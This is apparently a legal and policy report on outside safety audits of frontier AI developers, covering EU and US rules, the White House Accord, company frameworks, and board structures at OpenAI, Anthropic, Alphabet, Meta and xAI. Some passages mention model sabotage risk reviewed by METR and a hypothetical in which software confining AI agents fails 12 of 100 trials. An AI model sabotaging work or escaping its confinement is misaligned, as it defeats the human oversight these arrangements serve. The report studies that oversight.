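Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed the code by September 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but it can show its compliance in another way. The code therefore makes outside evaluation the expected practice but not a legal duty.

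The Commission has a stronger power of its own under Article 92 of the AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the company is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can require access to the model, including its source code.

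The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and a company cannot contract out of it. A company that denies access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Tarnbrook, 3% would be $60 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Unlike in the Illinois audit, the public authority chooses the experts for the Commission's evaluation. But these evaluations are occasional, so a developer might go years without one.

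### The instruments compared

All the US laws and bills below except SB 813, which concerns auditors, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Covered developers | Auditor chosen by | Scope | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million | Developer | Yearly compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report, by the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
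| California SB 53 | In force | Revenue above $500 million | No audit required | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | In the report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation of its other duties |
| California SB 813 | Approved 9 September 2026 | None obliged to hire an auditor | Whoever commissions the audit | State recognition of expert auditors | No duty on developers to publish an audit | None for going without an audit |
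| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million | No audit required | Framework and incident reports | Framework, by the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation of its other duties |
| New York S10373 | Bill; sent to committee in May 2026 | Same as the RAISE Act | Developer; from 2029, only among accredited verifiers | Yearly check of the framework, redactions and public statements | Summary, by the verifier | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
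| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; since split into separate bills | Revenue above $500 million | Developer, among licensed organisations | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Risk assessments, before each release | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill; under revision | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Developer | Yearly compliance with the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report, by the developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
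| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill; under revision | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Developer, among licensed organisations | Adequacy of safeguards, at least every six months | Summary and redacted report, by the developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Developer | Model evaluations and security reviews, with exceptions | Report to the AI Office | None for leaving the code; the AI Act's fines still apply |
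| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Commission | Compliance, or systemic risk | No duty on the developer to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

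## Can a company withdraw a voluntary promise of outside review?

A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise of outside review without anyone's permission. In September 2026, six US companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Five of them also mention outside reviewers or experts in their safety frameworks. Withdrawing such a promise becomes risky once someone else has a right to hold the company to it, or the law penalises the company for breaking it.

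### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

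1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

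The third layer is loosely worded. A laboratory that ran a few tests on one model might count as an evaluator without having audited anything. The company also decides what it intends its controls to do. If Tarnbrook PBC intended only to scan its agents' activity logs once a week, an auditor could confirm that the weekly scan took place and report that the control was operating as intended.

According to the National Law Review, the accord does not set auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and it does not require the results to be published. It also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard reports that they did not settle on a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as a form of corporate self-policing. The law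 firm Crowell & Moring also treats it as self-policing in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The National Law Review still sees some value in the approach, since a rule requiring companies to have working controls and let outsiders test them may outlast detailed technical rules. The accord also left open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories agreed to some at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee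 meet to review compliance. SpaceX attended for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

These dates make the promise easier to check, because a company will either have hired an auditor by the new year or not. But they do not specify who qualifies as an auditor or whether the public will see a report, and a company faces no penalty for missing them.

In November Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, which, according to Mathur,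 include compulsory independent audits and evaluators with access like an employee's. Amodei, whose company is one of the signatories, therefore wants the law to require much of what he had just promised voluntarily.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Most developers' frameworks leave outside review to the company's judgement. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which is typical, the company will work with third parties to evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside testing of its safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a model without any outside evaluation and still comply with this part of the framework, as long as it had decided that the release did not warrant one.

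The table gives the date of each version, because companies revise these documents often.

| Framework | When outsiders take part | Who decides | Who can change the clause, and with what notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Outsiders review some of the company's Risk Reports, in circumstances set by the policy | Anthropic applies the triggers and appoints the reviewers | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; the 2025 version required publication before a change took effect |
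| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | When OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI's management, advised by an internal safety group | Management, on the safety group's advice; no notice period |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Google may use outside evaluators if it needs their expertise | Google | Google; no notice period |
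| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Outside experts help to identify threats | Meta | Meta; no notice period |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | xAI may give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes | xAI | xAI; no notice period |

A clause that uses the word "may" is almost impossible to break, so a company has little reason to withdraw it. Anthropic's clause is firmer because it requires review in certain circumstances, but Anthropic can change those too. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability, changes to what the company redacts, and changes to the governance and review of the reports. Some of these changes may be improvements, but an outsider who wanted to hold Anthropic to its February rules on review would find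 that the company had revised them within six months.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) at least keeps the old text of safety goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One goal from February was to build an internal method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards that would match the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic announced in October that it had met this goal ahead of its January 2027 target. Readers can compare that claim with the original wording, but the company made the assessment itself.

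### Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up. It dropped this unconditional promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

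No outsider had to agree to the change. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The policy gave the trust no veto. Customers and employees who had chosen Anthropic because of the promise had no say.

Anthropic defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had promised for more capable models on its own. It had hoped that governments would follow with binding rules, but US politics had moved away from regulation.

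These are serious reasons, since the public might gain very little from a pause if rivals would overtake the company that paused. But the original promise was useful because it would have bound Anthropic when stopping was hard. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is much easier to keep, and Anthropic would probably be the first to judge whether it had one. If every developer adopted the same condition, none of them would have to pause in a close race. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a comparable exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

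Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thinks conflict with its reputation for caution. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list and discusses Amodei's reply, which listed other actions, including Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its delay of a model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices came at substantial cost to the company, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

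Amodei's examples, like the delay in November, are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding promise. But outsiders could not have required any of those decisions or stopped Anthropic from reversing them.

In the February rewrite, Anthropic also promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and, in some circumstances, to let independent experts see the full or lightly redacted text and publicly review its reasoning. According to thezvi, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since questioned the methods in an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders can therefore see more of how Anthropic reasons about risk than before, but the company has promised less about what it will do if that reasoning turns out badly.

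### How a promise can become a duty

A contract gives a specific outsider, such as the hospital group that buys access to Tarnbrook's chatbot, the right to insist on a review. An announcement on a website usually isn't a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return.

If the hospital group's agreement requires Tarnbrook to follow "its safety framework, as updated from time to time", Tarnbrook can delete the outside review from the framework and still comply with the contract. The hospital group could avoid this by copying the clause into the contract or attaching the framework as it stood on the day of signing. The evaluators who signed contracts with developers in autumn 2026 can likewise enforce whatever access those contracts gave them, but users of the models generally cannot enforce the contracts on the evaluators' behalf.

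Even without a contract, a US court may also enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Suppose Tarnbrook invited a laboratory to review its next model, the laboratory spent $300,000 on staff and equipment, and Tarnbrook then cancelled. The laboratory might recover the money, but a court would be much less likely to order Tarnbrook to proceed with the review.

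A public statement can make a company's later conduct deceptive, as California's attorney general alleges in his suit against OpenAI. Whether withdrawing the statement protects the company depends on when it does so. If Tarnbrook releases a model in June without the outside review it advertises, deleting the promise in July does not undo the misleading statement in June. If it had announced in May that it was ending the reviews, a new customer in June would have little to complain about.

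Existing customers are in a better position, because they may have bought a yearly subscription while the promise still stood. The FTC relied on a similar idea in a 2004 privacy case against Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had already collected. The FTC treated applying the new policy to the old information as an unfair practice. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory, and nobody has yet extended it to safety reviews.

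A signature on the accord might also count as a public statement. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, quotes the accord's closing words, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. A company could change its mind later without having lied. But if its internal messages showed that it had never planned to hire an auditor, an attorney general could argue that the statement was false when the company's executive signed it.

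A developer that sells shares to the public may also have to answer to investors for what it says about outside review. thezvi reports that Anthropic has filed its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first lists its shares. Investors who sue over a material false statement in it under the Securities Act of 1933 do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A developer that described its outside reviews there would need to be sure they were happening. Damages would compensate investors for the fall in the value of their shares, so the claim would not help a user harmed by the chatbot.

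A statute can require a company to follow its own published framework, as California's SB 53 already does and the Illinois Act soon will. If Tarnbrook's framework promised an outside review before every release, Tarnbrook would break the law by skipping one, even though neither statute itself requires such reviews.

The company can still change the framework. If the change is material, California requires it to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of the change after it takes effect. Signatories to the EU code of practice must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Neither rule lets an outsider block the change, though a company that has to explain itself publicly may hesitate to remove a popular safeguard just before a release.

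The law can also discourage generous promises. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. A company that did this would have one document for the regulator to enforce and a more ambitious one that it could treat as voluntary. Prosecutors might still use the second document in a deception case, or argue that it was part of the framework that the statute covers.

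### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor can enforce a founding promise, but it ended without an answer. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He claimed he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would publish its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which is an obligation to use property for a particular charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the company's restructuring and order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

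Musk had to show that his donations had created a trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025 because she considered this question "a toss-up". She found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

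The judge was more favourable to donors in January 2026, when she sent the case to trial. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because he had donated through an intermediary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she rejected this because accepting the argument would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement. She also cited a private note that Brockman wrote in 2017, which the public would probably never have seen without the lawsuit. He wrote about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

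After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Because he filed the federal case in August 2024, the trust claim could not be based on anything he knew about before August 2021.

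The dispute was therefore about when the time limit for suing had started to run. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors stopped after the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

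Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings about what someone knew and when. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a separate case about alleged theft of trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

The result shows how hard a founding promise is to enforce, even for a founder with almost unlimited money for lawyers, but it does not establish that a company may freely abandon one. A company may move away from its promise in public stages, each arguably small. A donor who waits for proof of a complete break may find that the time limit for suing began at an earlier stage.

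The same could happen to a promise of outside review. Suppose a donor gave the Tarnbrook Foundation $10 million in 2020 on the understanding that independent experts would examine every major model. In 2022 Tarnbrook published a new framework under which it "may" consult experts, and in 2026 it released a model that no outsider had seen. If the donor sued then, Tarnbrook could argue that the promise had ended in 2022. The donor would have a better case with a written gift agreement that made outside review a condition of the gift and required Tarnbrook to report each year on whether it had complied.

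California's attorney general has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so the state may still be able to sue after a donor's deadline has passed. This longer deadline protects only promises that attach to charitable property, which would not ordinarily include a promise Tarnbrook PBC made on its own website.

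## Who inside each company appoints the auditor and acts on the findings?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, managers usually choose the outsiders who test the models. A listed company's audit committee must choose its accounting firm, but no listing rule requires a board committee to choose safety assessors. In the White House Accord, the companies promised that an independent board committee would receive safety reports, but not that it would choose who writes them.

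The companies differ more in what can happen after a bad report, because that depends on which directors see it and who can replace them if they ignore it. Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to check, since Anthropic (2026) made its registration statement public on 26 October. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June, and AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. A company must publish a confidential statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. Until OpenAI does so, the main public evidence about it is its own description of its structure and the terms that two attorneys general announced in 2025.

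### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through special voting rights that let it alone appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. It held about 26% of the shares when OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. New investors can reduce that percentage without gaining a say over the board.

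The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, managers decide how to handle severe risks, and the committee can ask for information and review their decisions.

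Two attorneys general reviewed the restructuring because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a "statement of no objection", and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The terms Jennings announced included these:

- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them.
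- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The safety and security committee stays with the Foundation. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get.
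- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The second term is stricter than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit. If a safeguard would delay a product and cost $2 billion in sales, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the loss to stockholders. They could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to pay for the research its mission requires, and an outsider would find that argument hard to disprove.

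The two attorneys general can use their powers over charities to enforce what OpenAI promised them. Users and employees are not parties to either agreement and ordinarily could not sue over a breach. In autumn 2026, Bonta's office was still using a subpoena to ask for a full list of OpenAI's incidents, which suggests that the memorandum had not given it an easy way to get one.

None of the announced terms requires an outside audit. The committee could probably hire its own assessor, and would be well placed to do so because its members do not run the company. But it can rely entirely on what OpenAI's staff tell it, and it does not have to publish what it learns.

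The overlap between the two boards is a further weakness. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Even with two separate directors, most of the people judging the company's conduct could be the people who had approved it. However, because of the overlap, the Foundation's directors know the business well and would not have to wait to be briefed about a crisis.

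### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which investors in the offering can buy only Class A. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, receives one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees get Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters. Business partners mostly hold Class N, which normally has no vote.

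Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure with that of the New York Times, where a family trust holds most of the stock that elects about 70% of the board. No single founder controls Anthropic. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei would need the support of other founders.

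Anthropic created the trust because it thought PBC status was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status allows directors to consider the public interest but leaves them directly accountable only to stockholders. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports the newest appointment and expects the stock market listing to put the trust under more pressure.

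The trust gained its power over the board in stages, and its majority of seats has not always been a majority of sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force in early October. The charter gave the trust four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

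#### What the trustees can find out

Anthropic's charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions, such as selling most of the company's shares or transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the 2025 version of the company's scaling policy, executives also had to send the board and the trust their assessment of a model that had crossed a danger threshold, along with any outside feedback, before going ahead with it. The company can change that policy, whereas the right to notice is in the charter.

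As a stockholder, the trust could also demand board minutes under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, unless it has waived the right. The directors it elects can inspect much more. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware judge Travis Laster wrote that when a director is understood to act as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Anthropic might answer that the directors the trust elects are independent and don't represent it. The agreement that governs the trust could settle the question, but loops found that the agreement was still private in early October.

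Accounts of the trust's power also differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. By contrast, loops found only a right to notice and presumed that the trust would have to block an action through its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* similarly concludes from the registration statement that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

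#### Who can change the trust

Anthropic expected to make most changes to the trust with the trustees' agreement. Because the trust was an experiment, the company also added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained more seats. The charter does not contain this override. As loops points out, the charter requires the trust's consent to convert its special shares, so the override must be in the private agreement.

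In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the check on Anthropic's managers depends partly on the managers and their staff, who would usually gain if the share price rose. Anthropic could reasonably reply that outside investors cannot remove the trust on their own, and that trustees who choose their own successors need some check too. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

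The public cannot enforce the trust agreement in court, even though it is supposed to benefit from safer AI. The arrangement's lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

#### The board's safety committee

The members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust elected both, according to loops. Anthropic used an exemption for companies with a controlling stockholder to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

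A listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over Anthropic's balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range the company announced on 10 November. At that price, the minimum stake stockholders need to sue would fall from about $20 billion to $2 million.

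### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes because they own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta through a similar class of shares. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to a regulatory filing from before the merger, and he kept control when the company listed its shares in June 2026.

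The founders can outvote the other stockholders. Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies, so a director at Meta or SpaceX who insists on acting on a critical report may be opposing the person who can vote them off the board. Page and Brin no longer manage Alphabet from day to day and would have to agree with each other to remove a director, so Alphabet's directors have a little more freedom to act on such a report.

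SpaceX's stockholders also have less help from the law. The company is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the stock, for anyone who sues on the company's behalf. For a company worth $1 trillion, that could be as much as $30 billion.

All three companies must have an audit committee to oversee their accounts. Meta's committee also reviews major risks such as cybersecurity, and Alphabet's has long had a similar role. In 2024 some Alphabet investors proposed adding AI to the committee's written duties, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed.

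Stockholders have forced changes in areas other than AI safety. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle a suit in which stockholders blamed its directors for antitrust violations. It promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to assign oversight of risk and compliance to a separate board committee. That committee could also take up AI safety.

The three companies' frameworks all leave decisions about dangerous models to people below the board. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned those decisions to internal councils, Meta's relies on senior managers, and xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each risk.

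A regulator can impose a stronger arrangement, as the FTC did for privacy at Meta. In 2019 it fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion and required an independent privacy committee on its board. Only a supermajority of directors can remove a committee member. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, reports to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg still controls most of the shareholder votes, but he cannot choose a friendlier assessor on his own. Meta has no comparable duty for AI safety.

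### An internal audit team that reports to the board

An outside assessor may visit for a few weeks, so directors need someone who keeps checking after the assessor leaves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) proposed an internal team to do this. The paper found little evidence that anyone was then checking developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, rather than testing particular models. The proposal draws on practice in other industries, and no AI developer had tested it.

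The team's head, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board. Under the profession's standards, the board also has a say in appointing and removing this person. If the chief audit executive reported only to the chief executive, a critical report on a model the chief executive wanted to release might never reach the directors. At OpenAI, the team would probably have to report to two boards, because the team would work for the company but the safety committee belongs to the Foundation.

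Gomez and colleagues divide auditors' work into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behavior. At the level of the surrounding systems, they would check whether monitoring raises an alarm and who can access the model's weights. At the governance level, they would check whether the right people approved a release and had the information they needed.

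Each level can miss problems that another would catch. Equifax, a US credit agency, had documented procedures for handling security incidents but failed to fix a known weakness before hackers exploited it in 2017. An auditor who only read the procedures could have given it a good report. Good test results for a model also don't show that anyone would notice if a thief copied the model.

A developer could staff the audit team with its own employees, outsource the work entirely, or combine the two. Employees can examine secret material without taking it off the premises. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company other services, and the company would have to share more secrets with it. One proposal is to keep a chief audit executive on staff, bring in specialists, and require a waiting period before employees can audit controls they helped design.

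Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues think this suits governance, which changes slowly, but that findings about models go out of date much sooner. They suggest more frequent reviews of the riskiest areas after a serious incident, and quick one-off reviews that take six to eight weeks. But too many audits would take engineers away from safety work.

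An internal team could help outside auditors by keeping records between their visits, checking whether engineers fixed the problems the auditors found, and examining material too sensitive to show them. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly by considering the company's answers to a list of assumptions, without inspecting all the sensitive evidence. METR would have had more reason to rely on those answers if an internal auditor had checked them first.

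The outside auditor still has to decide how far to trust the company's employee. Under the standard ISA 610, financial auditors must judge whether the internal team is competent and objective, repeat some of its work, and take full responsibility for their own opinion. A safety auditor could follow the same rule, although some tests of AI models would be expensive to repeat.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have such a team. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta list their shares and Anthropic has applied to list, proposed the same rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Google, Meta and Anthropic therefore went further than Nasdaq requires when they promised internal teams in the White House Accord.

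### Where an adverse finding can stop

Suppose an outside assessor at each company tests the software that confines AI agents to their test environment. The software fails in 12 of 100 trials, and the assessor recommends stopping work on the most capable model until engineers fix the software.

At **OpenAI**, the report would go first to the staff who commissioned it. The internal safety group would advise managers, who would decide what to do. If the managers judge the risk acceptable and do not tell the safety and security committee how serious it is, the finding can stop with them. If Bonta is right that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings before the Hugging Face attack, those warnings stopped at about this point.

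If the committee does see the report, it can require a fix and hold back the model's release. Its power over training is less clear, because the announced terms mention halting a release and the failure happened before one. The committee could argue that pausing the training is one of the safeguards it may require. If the company refused, the Foundation could replace the directors, but the finding can again go unaddressed if the directors who sit on both boards side with the company. After that, only the attorneys general could act, and they would have to learn of the problem first.

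At **Anthropic**, managers would also get the report first and could decide that the failure was minor. If they passed it to the safety and risk committee, its two members could press for a pause and take the matter to the full board, which can order a pause. If the board refused, the trust could replace most of the directors. But the trust may not hear about a failed test, since the charter requires notice only for certain major actions. The trustees would also need to find new directors while the model was still in training, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees could overrule the trustees.

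At **Alphabet**, the assessor would report its findings to Google DeepMind's staff, who could take them to one of the internal councils. The board might never learn of them, because no published rule requires the councils to tell it. Directors who did learn of them could order a pause, and ignoring a known danger may breach their duty of loyalty. Page and Brin could replace directors who acted against their wishes.

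At **Meta**, safety staff could report the finding to senior managers, who could take it to Zuckerberg. If he rejected it, a director on the audit and risk committee could still raise it with the board. The board can legally overrule a chief executive, but Zuckerberg can remove the directors, so he probably has the final say unless a regulator or court becomes involved.

At **SpaceX**, findings follow a similar path but start with xAI's risk owner. A finding can stop with that person, with Musk as chief executive, or with a board that Musk elects. Stockholders who want to sue the directors might also face the Texas ownership threshold.

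From 2028, the Illinois audit will make it harder for managers to keep an adverse conclusion to themselves, because the company must publish a redacted report. But the law does not require any board member to order fixes for the problems the audit finds.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who oversees safety | Who hires outside assessors | Who receives their reports | Who can amend the arrangement |
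|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's safety and security committee | Managers; the committee could probably hire its own | Managers first; the committee can ask for them | The company's board and stockholders, but the Foundation must agree to lose its special rights; the attorneys general can enforce what OpenAI promised them |
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority; in the proposed structure, the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest | The board's safety and risk committee | Managers | Managers first; the 2025 policy also sent some to the board and the trust | The trustees together with the board or stockholders; a large majority of stockholders without the trustees |
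| Alphabet | Stockholders; Page and Brin have just over half of the votes | Internal councils, under the board | Managers | Managers and the councils | Google can change its framework; the board and the founders' votes can change the charter |
| Meta | Stockholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | Senior managers; the board's audit and risk committee reviews major risks | Managers | Managers | Meta can change its framework; the board and Zuckerberg's votes can change most of the charter |
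| SpaceX (xAI) | Stockholders; Musk has most of the votes | xAI's risk owners, under Musk and the board | Managers | Managers | xAI can change its framework; the board and Musk's votes can change most of the charter |

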